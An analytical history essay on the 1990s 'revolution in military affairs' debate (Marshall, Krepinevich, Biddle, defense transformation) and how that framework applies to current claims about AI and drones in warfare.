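# The 1990s revolution in military affairs debate as a precedent for claims about AI and war

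## How the Pentagon came to expect a revolution in war, 1973–1998

A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a major change in how armed forces fight that occurs when they combine new technology with new operational concepts and organizations. Common examples are the German armored offensives at the start of the Second World War, the aircraft carrier and the nuclear missile. In the early 1990s a small Pentagon office argued that another such change was beginning, based on precision weapons, sensors and computer networks. The idea spread through the American defense establishment, drew heavy criticism and became the basis of a program to rebuild the armed forces. Analysts who ask today whether artificial intelligence and drones are revolutionizing war often return to this episode because a government was trying to recognize a military revolution in its early stages.

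The Pentagon created the Office of Net Assessment in 1973 to compare long-term military trends in the United States and its rivals. Its first director, Andrew Marshall, was an economist who had spent more than two decades at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force. He stayed in the post until 2015. The office commanded no forces and bought no weapons, so its effect depended on who read its work. *The Office of Net Assessment and U.S. Defense Policy*, a history based partly on interviews with former senior officials, puts its influence highest under defense secretaries Harold Brown and Donald Rumsfeld and lowest under Caspar Weinberger and William Cohen.

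### A Soviet theory about American weapons

The theory of a revolution in military affairs came from the Soviet General Staff. According to *The Likely Future Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010), from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington research institute, Soviet writers already counted two revolutions in the twentieth century. The first began with motor vehicles, aircraft and chemical weapons in the First World War, and the second with atomic weapons and ballistic missiles. From the mid-1970s they discussed a third, in which accurate conventional weapons would do much of what nuclear weapons could.

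Soviet theorists worried about the balance of forces in Central Europe. The Soviet Union had invested heavily in tanks, armored vehicles and tactical aircraft since the late 1960s, and by the late 1970s Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov believed that the threat from NATO had shrunk considerably. According to *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts 2013), the theorists feared that American precision weapons would cancel out that investment. They called the new threat a reconnaissance-strike complex, which combined wide-area sensors, precision munitions, and an automated command network that linked the two quickly enough to hit a target before it moved.

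In 1978 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a program called Assault Breaker. An airborne radar would find armored columns moving up well behind the front, and missiles would deliver guided submunitions to them within minutes. By the end of 1982, tests in New Mexico had shown that the scheme was feasible. Soviet authors expected such systems to reach ten times deeper than the weapons of the Second World War, with each shot having a 60 to 90 percent chance of destroying its target. In 1984 the Soviet marshal Nikolai Ogarkov predicted that the destructive potential of conventional weapons would rise at least tenfold.

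If that was right, a defender who waited to be attacked would probably lose. Soviet and Russian writers concluded that the line between front and rear would disappear, that states would have less warning of an attack, and that a state might have to strike first to defend itself.

Marshall's office initially used the Soviet theory against the Soviet Union. In his foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), the published edition of the office's 1992 assessment, Marshall recalled noticing the Soviet writings in the mid-to-late 1970s. American engineers were laying the groundwork for the change, while Soviet officers analyzed its consequences. Since the Soviets seemed so concerned, the office concluded that further American investment in reconnaissance-strike complexes would be useful for worrying them more. Dima Adamsky's *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution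 in Military Affairs* similarly finds that the United States led in developing the technology, but that the Soviet military understood its significance first and the Pentagon took almost a decade to accept it.

Marshall later took up the question of whether the Soviets were correct. A working group he chaired with the economist Charles Wolf in the mid-1980s advised the Pentagon to expect major change in warfare over the next twenty years. Around the end of 1990, he asked Andrew Krepinevich, an Army lieutenant colonel new to his staff, for a firmer answer.

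### The 1992 assessment

Krepinevich completed his assessment in July 1992. He kept the Soviet term "military-technical revolution" and defined it as a fundamental change in military operations that occurs when new technologies are built into military systems and combined with new operational concepts and adapted organizations. He expected military capabilities to become at least an order of magnitude greater than those of the previous 10 to 20 years. He thought the change was probably in its early stages and could continue for another one or two decades, but that its size would make it revolutionary however long it took.

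He described future war as a contest between "hiders" and "finders". Forces that an enemy could identify and track would be at high risk of destruction anywhere in their own country, so armies would strike many important targets at once instead of fighting their way to them one by one. Heavy tanks, manned aircraft, large surface warships and large satellites would then lose their central place in the American arsenal. Their replacements would be smaller and stealthier, give up some armor for mobility, and depend on a network for much of their effect.

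Krepinevich did not recommend scrapping the old equipment. He argued that the United States had no rival able to compete at this level, that its existing weapons compared well with those of likely opponents, and that a force bought too early might soon be out of date. He also pointed out that Germany had carried out its armored offensives without making every division a panzer division.

The assessment is most useful now for its list of what the revolution still lacked. The armed forces had not yet joined their reconnaissance networks to their weapons networks, and they were still poor at judging what a strike had destroyed. Hardly anyone had written operational concepts for the new systems, and Krepinevich expected this to slow the revolution considerably. No event had yet proved that war had changed, as the fall of France did in 1940. He also expected opponents to respond with decoys, tunnels,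 electronic countermeasures and nuclear weapons, or by staying so close to American troops that long-range fire was of little use.

The declassified original of the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992) includes a covering memorandum in which Marshall compared the American position to that of the early 1920s, when a military revolution was beginning, the country had no major enemy and budgets were likely to be small. He told the secretary of defense that there was time to think. He advised the Pentagon to manage its post-Cold War cuts first and start experimenting with new concepts of operation two or three years later. He admitted that his working groups had explored large land-air campaigns much more fully than war at sea or in space.

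He also reported a "surprising degree of consensus" that a revolution was under way. That consensus deserves some caution as evidence, because Marshall later said he had many panels discuss the question in the hope of giving people a shared vocabulary. Participants who learn a theory's terms together may well come to agree on its claims too.

### Marshall's 1993 memorandum and the change of name

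Marshall set out his thinking in an August 1993 memorandum, *Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions*. His best-known forecast was that long-range precision strike might become "the dominant operational approach". CSBA's *Precision Strike* treats this as speculation and says many observers at the time presumed such weapons would spread rapidly. They did not, and twenty years later Watts still described long-range precision strike as virtually an American monopoly.

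RAND's *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations* (Hundley, 1999) quotes Marshall objecting in 1993 to the phrase "the military revolution" because it could suggest that the change was already complete. He preferred to speak of an emerging or potential revolution, and of a hypothesis about the next couple of decades. He thought the intellectual part was missing. *Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions*, a post by the historian Christopher Lawrence named after the memorandum, highlights Marshall's statement that the most important task of the next few years was to search more actively for insights into long-term changes in doctrine, concepts of operation and organization.

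In a May 1994 memorandum, reprinted in part in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011), Marshall wrote that he would cut the size of the forces further, and even the readiness of some units, to free money for long-term work. He wanted the next 10 to 20 years to be a period of experimentation.

The forecast period kept moving later. In 1992 Krepinevich wrote of another one or two decades. Marshall's 1994 memorandum put the revolution 20 to 30 years ahead. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution*, he told a Senate committee in 1995 that his office was investigating a change over the next "twenty to fifty years". The earliest of these dates is 2002 and the latest 2045. This wide range reflected the uncertainty, but it also meant that almost no near-term event could count against the hypothesis.

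In the same years, "revolution in military affairs" replaced "military-technical revolution" as the name. Krepinevich attributes the change mainly to readers who took the older term to refer chiefly, or even solely, to technology. FitzSimonds and van Tol (1994), two naval officers on Marshall's staff, gave much the same reason, that people increasingly recognized the importance of doctrine and organization and the old term drew attention away from both. The new term omitted the word "technical" but was also Soviet in origin.

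### The four elements, and the aircraft carrier

Krepinevich brought the historical argument to a wider public in *Cavalry to Computer*, a 1994 article in The National Interest. He counted as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century. Each required technological change, systems development, operational innovation and organizational adaptation. Major armies usually acquired new technology at about the same time, so the winners were those that did better at the last two.

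The American development of carrier aviation, which Hundley follows in some detail, shows how the elements fit together and how long they can take.

The technology arrived early and was widely available. Aircraft and radio both appeared between about 1900 and 1915. Britain launched the first air raid from ships in 1914, years before any other navy had a working carrier, but the American and Japanese navies went on to develop carrier warfare.

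Systems development took much longer. From the early 1910s the US Navy tried seaplanes, flying boats, wheeled aircraft, rigid airships, blimps and kite balloons. It tried basing them on land, on tenders, on ships with catapults and on ships with flat decks. More than twenty years passed before it concentrated on wheeled aircraft flying from flat-decked ships that could keep up with the fleet.

Operational innovation began modestly, with naval aviators trying to help the battleships by scouting for them, reporting where their shells fell and protecting them from air attack. In 1928 the staff of the fleet's aircraft squadrons started to think about carriers operating on their own. In an exercise the following year, the carrier *Saratoga* and a single cruiser left the main force, circled around the opposing fleet and launched 66 aircraft that, in theory, destroyed the locks of the Panama Canal.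 The Navy's 1938 war plan against Japan still had the carriers accompanying the battleships.

Organizational change involved careers as well as formations. The Navy created a Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921, and Rear Admiral William Moffett led it until 1933. From the mid-1930s only qualified naval aviators could command carriers and naval air stations, so an ambitious young officer no longer had to leave flying to reach high rank. The Navy eventually built task forces around the carrier, though many admirals remained doubtful until the Battle of Midway in June 1942.

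The case fits the theory well, but it also shows that the four elements explain a revolution better than they predict one. An observer in 1930 would have seen the technology, some of the systems and a striking exercise, but would have had no sure way to know that carrier aviation would succeed and that the airship, another serious naval program of the time, would fail. Hundley estimates that failed revolutions are about as common as successful ones.

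### Hundley's test

Hundley defined a revolution in military affairs more strictly, as a shift in the basic model of some part of warfare that makes a core competency of a dominant military power obsolete or irrelevant, creates a new core competency in a new dimension of war, or both. A core competency is an ability that underlies a whole set of military capabilities, such as a battleship fleet's accurate long-range gunnery. The carrier met the first condition by destroying the value of that gunnery, and the nuclear-armed intercontinental missile met the second by creating a new form of war.

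Hundley considered his definition logically similar to Krepinevich's, but a change can meet one and not the other. Krepinevich's is based on a large gain in effectiveness, often tenfold or more, along with new concepts and organizations. Hundley's requires the change to make someone's established way of fighting useless or to open a new dimension of warfare. An air force that became ten times better at bombing bridges would not meet Hundley's definition if the improvement had neither effect.

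By this standard, he thought it was too soon to tell whether the current revolution qualified. It would qualify, for example, if the US Air Force could reliably stop an armored division or a larger force with precision submunitions, in varied terrain and against air defenses, without help from the Army's own armor, because tank warfare would then be irrelevant as a core competency. That had not happened. He also saw reason in history to doubt that the United States would bring about such a revolution, since dominant powers rarely start revolutions that threaten their own strengths. The US Navy's carriers were the only clear exception he knew of.

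### What the Gulf War seemed to prove

The Gulf War convinced most of the people who came to believe in the revolution in the 1990s. In early 1991 an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in six weeks with very few losses, and television audiences saw guided bombs strike individual buildings. The reconnaissance-strike complex seemed to have arrived, though the political scientist Stephen Biddle would later explain the war's outcome quite differently.

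The details of the Gulf War air campaign were less impressive. CSBA reports that about 92 percent of the more than 230,000 munitions used were unguided, and Krepinevich pointed out that US aircraft had dropped about as many laser-guided bombs over Southeast Asia in 1972 as they did in the Gulf. On the first night a stealth aircraft hit a Baghdad telephone exchange with one laser-guided bomb, but Watts notes that intelligence had found the building beforehand and that the pilot followed essentially the same targeting process as American bomber crews in the Second World War. Moving targets were harder to find, and the Americans had little success against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles.

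For these reasons he called it a precursor war. He compared it to Cambrai in November 1917, where nearly 500 British tanks broke the German front within hours but the British commanders had no plan for what to do next. American forces in 1991 had shown no dramatic change in doctrine and no major new organizations, so two of his four elements were absent, and a revolution required all four. A Defense Science Board task force estimated after the war that guided munitions were 12 to 20 times as effective as unguided ones for each target destroyed. Anyone who looked only for a tenfold gain in a weapon's performance could therefore have concluded that the revolution was complete.

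Stephen Peter Rosen, in a 2010 essay in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, concludes that the Gulf War was not a major factor in shaping Marshall's own ideas. He traces them to earlier work on Soviet nuclear doctrine and to intelligence about Soviet military thought in the 1970s and 1980s. He adds that the war may have inhibited more innovative thinking about the RMA in the American military generally. Rosen says he relied on public material and personal impressions, not the office's internal documents, so his essay cannot settle the point alone. But the dates support him. In December 1990, before the air campaign began, Marshall was discussing with Krepinevich how military competition might change, and the working group with Wolf had reported years earlier.

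Marshall told the secretary of defense in 1992 that Desert Storm had played a major role in creating the consensus that a revolution in war was under way. The victory may plausibly have slowed innovation too. FitzSimonds and van Tol observed at the time that armed forces that have just succeeded probably feel less need to change. Officers who see a revolution in such a victory may also conclude that they have already carried it out.

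### The stronger thesis

By the middle of the decade, Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 1994 to 1996, was promoting a bolder version of the idea. He argued that the United States could combine its sensors, communications and precision weapons into a "system of systems" that would let commanders see almost everything of importance on a large battlefield as it happened. He later titled his book *Lifting the Fog of War*, after the old metaphor for the uncertainty commanders face.

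Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka popularized the term "network-centric warfare" in a January 1998 article in *Proceedings*, the US Naval Institute's magazine. They argued that combat power comes increasingly from the network that joins ships, aircraft and troops, and less from each of these individually. Units that shared one picture of the battle, they wrote, could coordinate without waiting for orders and act quickly enough to close off the enemy's options one after another. They borrowed Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb from the computer industry that a network's value grows roughly with the square of the number of its members. Ten units have 45 possible links between pairs, and twenty have 190. But counting links doesn't show how much fighting power each one adds, which is an empirical question.

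Marshall proposed that a change in warfare was probably coming over several decades, that its form was unknown, that another country might exploit it first, and that its success depended on concepts and organizations nobody had yet worked out. Owens, Cebrowski and Garstka described the form of the change and expected American forces to benefit from it soon, largely by connecting systems they already had or had on order. Evidence that an enemy could still hide would therefore seriously weaken Owens's position but have little effect on Marshall's. The two positions were never wholly separate, though. Krepinevich had written at length about "information dominance" in 1992, while warning that decoys, weather, terrain and vegetation could all undermine it.

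In the Quadrennial Defense Review of 1997, the Pentagon committed itself to rebuilding the forces. The idea thus had its largest success under William Cohen, a secretary with whom Marshall's office had little influence. Two years later Hundley found several candidates for the core of "the RMA", among them long-range fires, information warfare, the system of systems and network-centric warfare, but no agreement on a short list. The Pentagon was also planning to replace old elements of its forces before the new ones had been tested in battle. Hundley warned that most armed forces in the past had added new elements to their existing structure and replaced the old ones only after such a test.

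Marshall's office kept working long after the debate of the 1990s. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it closed in March 2025, but the Pentagon has reportedly restored it since.

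## Biddle's critique and the record of defense transformation, 1996–2009

Biddle (1996) argued in *Victory Misunderstood* that believers in the revolution had misread the Gulf War, their best evidence. He accepted that American technology was superior and that it mattered, but claimed that it produced such a one-sided result only because the Iraqi army made serious mistakes. The article started a debate in the journal *International Security*, and over the next decade the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq tested both sides' arguments.

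### The loss rate to be explained

The Coalition sent 795,000 troops against Iraq and lost 240 of them, fewer than one in 3,000. The Israeli loss rate in 1967 was more than ten times as high, and the German rate in Poland and France in 1939–40 more than twenty times. Even the best forecast published before the war overestimated losses by a factor of three, and some official projections reportedly did so by a factor of more than 200. Biddle set out to explain this low loss rate rather than the victory itself, which had surprised nobody.

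Biddle first considered air power. Six weeks of bombing destroyed about half of Iraq's tanks in the theater, but roughly 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armored vehicles survived. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, lost less than 24 percent of its tanks. Conscripts at the border surrendered in large numbers, but the Guard fought back and at one point counterattacked after dark. By Biddle's most cautious count, 600 tanks and 600 other armored vehicles resisted the ground attack. They destroyed 15 Coalition tanks and perhaps 25 other armored vehicles, whereas Arab armies with 2,250 tanks had destroyed about 300 Israeli tanks in 1967.

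Better ground weapons did not explain the result either. The Army's M1A1 tank had advanced armor, a powerful 120 mm gun, and thermal sights, which detect heat through darkness and dust. Most Marine tank crews fought in a 1960s model with none of these, yet the Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army. At the Army's training center in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1s almost always lost mock battles to a highly practiced opposing force that simulated the Soviet-designed T-72, the Guard's main tank.

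Some critics of the revolution thesis attributed the Coalition's low losses to Iraqi incompetence. Biddle agreed that the Iraqis were incompetent but noted that armies had met weak opponents before. British forces fighting the Italians in North Africa in 1941 and Argentine conscripts in 1982 still had loss rates at least ten times the Coalition's.

Biddle argued that technology and skill multiplied each other's effects. Iraqi Republican Guard crews parked their vehicles behind piles of loose sand instead of digging them in. American tank rounds passed through both the sand and the vehicles, and because the piles were the only features on a flat desert, American gunners could see where to aim from thousands of meters away. Iraqi outposts gave no warning of the American approach, although a one-word radio message would have been enough. After weeks of air attack, crews had also learned to stay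 away from their vehicles, so many mistook the first tank shells for another air raid and ran to their shelters.

The same mistakes would have done Iraq much less harm against older weapons. But a careful defender could have avoided most of the damage, since thermal sights cannot detect a tank properly concealed below ground level. Biddle therefore expected new technology to widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but to change little in wars between equally skilled ones.

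### Refighting the Battle of 73 Easting

On February 26, 1991, three troops of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment advanced through a sandstorm into a Republican Guard brigade near a map line called 73 Easting. They destroyed 113 Iraqi armored vehicles and lost one Bradley, a lightly armored fighting vehicle, to Iraqi fire. Researchers from the Army, DARPA and the Institute for Defense Analyses later surveyed the battlefield, interviewed the participants and reconstructed the battle minute by minute. Biddle used this record and Janus, an Army combat model, to simulate the battle under different conditions.

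| Run | US advantages | Iraqi errors | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Thermal sights, air supremacy | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
| A | Thermal sights, air supremacy | Neither | Almost 50 |
| B | Thermal sights, air supremacy | No warning | 5 |
| C | Thermal sights, air supremacy | Poor positions | About 2 |
| D | Air supremacy only | Poor positions | 39 |
| E | Air supremacy only | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
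| F | Neither | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |
| G | Thermal sights, air supremacy, but a strung-out formation | Poor positions, no warning | More than 25 |

In run A the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. The defenders stayed out of sight until the attackers came close, so thermal sights could not detect them at long range. In runs B and C, correcting only one of the two errors hardly helped the Iraqis. In run G the American units arrived in small groups and could not destroy enough of the defenders before coming into their view.

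The runs also show that technology mattered. In an attack on badly prepared positions, removing the thermal sights raised American losses from about 2 vehicles to 39 (compare runs C and D).

Janus gives every crew American-level skill unless the user introduces errors, so the simulated Iraqis in run A were far better soldiers than the real ones, and correcting two mistakes would not have saved the real brigade. The Army's simulations assumed shallower positions that always left the tank's turret exposed, and their results were much closer to runs B and C. Run A's dramatic figure therefore depends on exactly how the defenders dig in.

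None of runs A to G combines older American technology with an error-free defense, so they cannot show how much the new technology helps against a skilled enemy. That is the most important question for the revolution thesis, and Biddle's evidence on it came mainly from the training center and earlier wars.

### The 1997 replies

Daryl Press argued that the outcome was overdetermined, meaning that either superior technology or superior skill alone would have produced it. He relied on two battles, which Biddle (1997) examined in detail in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*. At the Burqan oil field, Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi counterattack without loss, which Press took as proof that skill was enough. Biddle replied that the Marines had been defending or striking Iraqis in the open, and that both are easier than assaulting prepared positions, which most Coalition units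 had to do.

Press's other case was Wadi al Batin, where he thought the M1's armor made it nearly invulnerable even at close range. Biddle counted at least 76 Iraqi T-72s there, which scored between four and 11 hits at point-blank range. Iraqi gunners still destroyed four M1A1s by hitting the thinner armor at the side or rear.

Biddle's argument was stronger in both cases, but only on the narrow question he had set, which was why the Coalition lost so few troops. Press was explaining why the victory was one-sided, and his broader point still holds. The Coalition would very probably have beaten Iraq easily with either advantage alone.

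Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that Biddle had generalized from one short battle, 73 Easting, and neglected air power. They offered "situation awareness", an accurate picture of the battlefield, as a better explanation. Thomas Keaney also stressed the air campaign. Biddle answered that the simulations filled only about eight of his article's 40 pages, and that the supposedly blinded Iraqi army had moved about five divisions into the path of the main American attack after the ground war began. Iraqi troops had also shown the same poor skills against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious threat from the air. This evidence makes it hard to blame Iraqi incompetence on the bombing. The objection about 73 Easting is still partly valid, because although other battles fit the pattern, the loss figures come from a single engagement on flat desert.

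Mahnken and Watts were also right that no analysis of 1991 could rule out a revolution in later decades, as Biddle had written in the original article. He replied that a theory too vague to be contradicted was also too vague to guide policy, and that the burden of proof lay with those who predicted radical change. This part of the exchange concerned Marshall's open-ended version of the thesis, which Biddle had not refuted, though he had weakened the main evidence for it.

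### The modern system

In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle turned his explanation of one war into a general theory. The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a commentary on the book, contrasts it with the claim that today's battlefield is qualitatively different from past ones. Biddle thought that firepower had made mass movement in the open suicidal by 1914, and that later weapons had only extended the distance at which exposed troops could be killed.

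By 1918 armies had found an answer, which Biddle called the modern system. Soldiers use terrain for cover and concealment, spread out, and move in small groups while others fire to suppress the enemy. Infantry, tanks and artillery work together so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. On a larger scale, commanders defend in depth, keep reserves and concentrate their forces at selected points. The system requires long training and junior leaders who can act independently, and some governments cannot or will not accept the political and social consequences.

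Biddle tested his theory with three historical cases, statistics on past wars and battles, and the 73 Easting simulations. He looked for cases in which the theory and a simple comparison of weapons and numbers predicted different results. In March 1918 the German army broke through badly handled British defenses and advanced about 40 miles without any decisive advantage in weapons. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, the British attacked in Normandy with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans, but a German force with about 230 tanks stopped them and destroyed some 500 British and Canadian tanks. The third case was the Gulf War.

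He also compared the age of each side's weapons in land wars between 1956 and 1992 and found an average difference of less than three years. Technological superiority therefore cannot explain the outcomes of most of those wars. But if large gaps were rare, a statistical test of past wars is a poor guide to what a large gap would do, and advocates of the revolution expected the United States to open one.

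### Precision bombing and the war in Afghanistan

By the time *Military Power* appeared, the Pentagon had taken defense transformation, its program to rebuild the armed forces around the revolution thesis, much further. Donald Rumsfeld made it a priority when he became defense secretary in 2001 and put Cebrowski, the advocate of network-centric warfare, in charge of a new Office of Force Transformation. The wars of the 1990s had encouraged confidence in that thesis. Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* describes how the Balkan campaigns persuaded Americans that air power could largely achieve their goals, even though substantial Bosnian and Kosovar forces were fighting on the ground.

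Precision bombing spread quickly through American forces. Guided weapons made up about 8 percent of the munitions used in the Gulf War, roughly 30 percent in Kosovo in 1999, nearly 60 percent in Afghanistan in 2001–02 and 68 percent in the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Much of the growth came from a satellite guidance kit that cost around $20,000, fitted onto ordinary bombs and worked through cloud.

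In Afghanistan, small teams of American special forces joined local militias and directed these bombs onto Taliban positions. Kabul fell in five weeks and Kandahar in two months. The combination of commandos, heavy bombers and local infantry was the kind of new operational concept Marshall had called for, though the Americans largely improvised it.

Biddle studied the Afghan campaign for the Army War College in 2002 and found that the bombing worked best in the first weeks, when many Taliban fighters were in plain view. Their better-trained al Qaeda allies soon learned to dig in and hide. At Bai Beche in early November 2001, defenders in old Soviet trenches survived two days of heavy bombing, and the US-backed militias had to take the position by assault.

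Operation Anaconda, in March 2002, was a harder test of the idea that sensors could lift the fog of war. Before sending infantry into the Shah-i-Kot valley, American commanders searched an area of about ten kilometers by ten with every available surveillance system. According to Biddle, they found fewer than half of the al Qaeda positions that their troops eventually identified. Eight Americans died in the operation. The search fell short even though conditions were unusually good for the "system of systems" that Owens had promoted, since the enemy had no air force and few ways to disrupt American sensors.

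### Iraq after 2003

In 2003 a ground force well under half the size of the one in 1991 took Baghdad in three weeks, with fewer than 200 Coalition deaths. Supporters of transformation credited speed, precision and better information. Biddle again pointed to Iraqi errors, above all the failure to prepare Baghdad and other cities for a serious defense. Both explanations predict a quick victory over an army as badly handled as Iraq's, so the invasion is weak evidence for choosing between them. Heavy tanks led the final drive into Baghdad, however, which counts against Krepinevich's forecast about them.

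The occupation went differently. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told the Senate that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. The Pentagon's civilian leaders rejected the estimate and planned for far fewer. Insurgents hid among civilians and attacked with roadside bombs. American sensors could detect tanks in a sandstorm but could not distinguish insurgents from civilians. In 2007 the United States sent about 30,000 more troops. Nearly 4,500 American service members had died in Iraq by the end of 2011.

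Brookings (2016) concludes that Iraq and Afghanistan exposed the limits of standoff warfare, or striking from a distance, and the problems with tightly restricting the use of US ground forces. But the insurgency doesn't confirm Biddle's theory either, because *Military Power* deals with conventional wars for territory and makes no prediction about how to govern an occupied city.

### Future Combat Systems

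The Army's largest transformation program was Future Combat Systems, a family of light armored vehicles, drones, robots and sensors joined by one network. The Army wanted to send a brigade anywhere in the world within four days, so it planned vehicles light enough for its transport aircraft, at about 20 tons compared with around 70 for an M1 tank. The network was meant to protect the crews by letting them find and destroy the enemy before the enemy could shoot.

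The Army began full development of Future Combat Systems in 2003, when most of the critical technologies were still immature. Its cost estimate rose from about $92 billion to about $160 billion in three years, and independent Pentagon estimates exceeded $200 billion. The vehicles grew to nearly 30 tons as engineers added protection. Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced in April 2009 that he would cancel the vehicles, and the Pentagon ended the program that summer after spending about $18 billion. Gates objected that the design relied on information to make up for thin armor, ignoring what American troops had learned from roadside bombs and close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan.

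Poor management explains part of the failure, and a better-run program might have produced a useful network. But the central design choice depended on having near-complete knowledge of the battlefield, which American forces had lacked in Operation Anaconda the year before development began. The Army had also ignored Krepinevich and Hundley, who both took the revolution seriously but warned against buying a new force too early or before a test in battle.

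### China and the balance sheet in 2009

The forecast that precision weapons would become central to war was right, at least for the United States. Marshall's warning that a rival might exploit the same technology was also right. China's armed forces studied the Gulf War closely and from 1993 prepared for what they called local wars under high-tech conditions. By 2008 they had deployed more than a thousand short-range ballistic missiles opposite Taiwan, along with longer-range missiles that could reach American air bases in Japan. They were also developing a ballistic missile to hit aircraft carriers at sea. Biddle's modern system is less useful against this threat than against an attack on infantry, because a runway cannot disperse and a carrier has no terrain to hide behind.

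But China had not used these weapons in war, and their effectiveness depended partly on their operators. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), a Chinese military encyclopedia's list of lessons from the Gulf War includes control of the electromagnetic spectrum, air attack and logistics but omits the Coalition's superior training. China may therefore have made the same mistake that Biddle found in American accounts of the war.

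Krepinevich had written in The National Interest that military revolutions could let small and medium-sized powers "steal a march" on larger ones. But by 2009, the most serious challenger was a very large power with a fast-growing economy.

Most of the failures of these years count only against the stronger thesis of Owens and Cebrowski, who promised near-total battlefield knowledge and a quick advantage from it. Operation Anaconda and the cancellation of Future Combat Systems are strong evidence against that promise. The war in Iraq discredited the belief that a small, networked force would be enough for any war. Marshall had promised none of this, and his forecast period still had decades to run.

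One of two failures that do count against Marshall and his office is Krepinevich's 1992 forecast that tanks, manned aircraft and large warships would lose their central role. By 2009, well into the "one or two decades" he had allowed, American forces still depended on all of them. Marshall later gave longer dates, so this record doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it still counts against the forecast.

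The other failure concerns priorities. In 1994, Marshall proposed giving up some force size and readiness for long-term work. In 1996, Biddle warned against funding modernization at the expense of training and readiness. Marshall's advice made sense if the United States had a long period without a major war ahead of it, as he assumed. It had less than a decade, and in January 2007 the Bush administration asked for 92,000 more soldiers and Marines.

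## Forecasts of AI's effect on war measured against the 1990s framework, 2014–2026

In November 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a search for new military technology that he hoped would grow into a "third offset strategy". An offset strategy uses better technology to make up for an opponent's larger numbers. Pentagon officials counted two earlier ones, based on nuclear weapons in the 1950s and on precision weapons and stealth aircraft in the 1970s and 1980s. By 2014 China and Russia had precision weapons too, and Hagel wanted to regain a clear lead, mainly through robotics and artificial intelligence.

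Robert Work ran the effort as deputy secretary of defense. He knew the earlier debate well from his years at CSBA under its president, Krepinevich. He later headed the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington research institute. *20YY*, which he and Shawn Brimley published there in January 2014, argued that unmanned and increasingly autonomous machines would bring a new era of warfare. The strategy he pursued in office stayed closer to what American forces already had. He wanted to put AI into the networks that joined sensors to weapons, so that machines would sift the data and people could decide faster. He also wanted to pair crewed aircraft and vehicles with uncrewed ones.

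In 2017 Work set up Project Maven, which used computer vision to search drone video for people and vehicles. He left the Pentagon that summer and the phrase "third offset" soon dropped out of official use, but Maven continued. Six years after Maven's launch, CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to Answer* addressed whether AI had spread from Maven to the rest of the department. Its best example was a Ukrainian army unit with two software engineers, who built a program to find camouflaged targets and improved it using soldiers' feedback.

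### The four elements applied to AI

Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, has made the most direct use of the 1990s framework. In *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"* (2022), he looked for each of Krepinevich's four elements in American and Chinese military AI.

He found fast but uneven technological change. AI had improved greatly at language, vision and decision support, but it was brittle outside its training conditions and easy for an adversary to fool. New military systems, such as drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, were mostly at an early stage. He saw little operational innovation, since American concepts still centered on long-range fire and maneuver, with AI as an aid. Neither country had reorganized its forces around AI. He expected evolutionary change over the next decade or so. *The "AI RMA"*, a longer paper by Daniels that won a prize named after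 Marshall, concluded that AI was more likely in the near term to help complete the reconnaissance-strike revolution than to start a new one.

Daniels published the 2022 article three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and his assessment of the technology has become outdated the fastest. Maven now includes Anthropic's language model Claude. According to an intelligence official cited in Steckler's (2026) study for the Carnegie Endowment, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and Claude raised it to 5,000. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" force.

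His forecast about reconnaissance and strike has proved much more accurate. In 1992 Krepinevich complained that the armed forces had not yet joined their reconnaissance networks to their weapons networks, and Maven closes much of that gap. Steckler finds that Maven greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes on Iran in 2026 without changing how the United States fights. The organizational changes Steckler describes mostly concern how the Pentagon buys equipment.

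Daniels also listed signs that a larger change was near, including learning methods that need less computing power, AI whose reasoning soldiers can inspect, dependable ways to test military AI, and new doctrine built around AI. A 2026 essay on the defense website War on the Rocks argues that the Pentagon has removed many of its own rules that had slowed adoption over the previous 18 months, but questions whether it can test AI systems before deploying them.

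China has moved further on doctrine. In 2022 Daniels described "intelligentization", the idea of building military operations around AI, as a concept that some Chinese strategists discussed. By mid-2025, according to RAND (2026), it was a top priority of Xi Jinping and a means of matching or surpassing the American military by mid-century. Steckler cites reports that China is training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. Daniels could not find this sort of operational innovation four years earlier, although training soldiers in these methods does not prove that they work in war.

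The main limit of Daniels's test was its choice of countries. He studied the United States and China, the two leading developers of AI, but Krepinevich had warned that smaller powers might exploit a revolution first, and Britain had aircraft carrier technology early but lost its lead. An analyst who looks for new concepts and organizations only in the United States and China could miss them in Ukraine or Iran.

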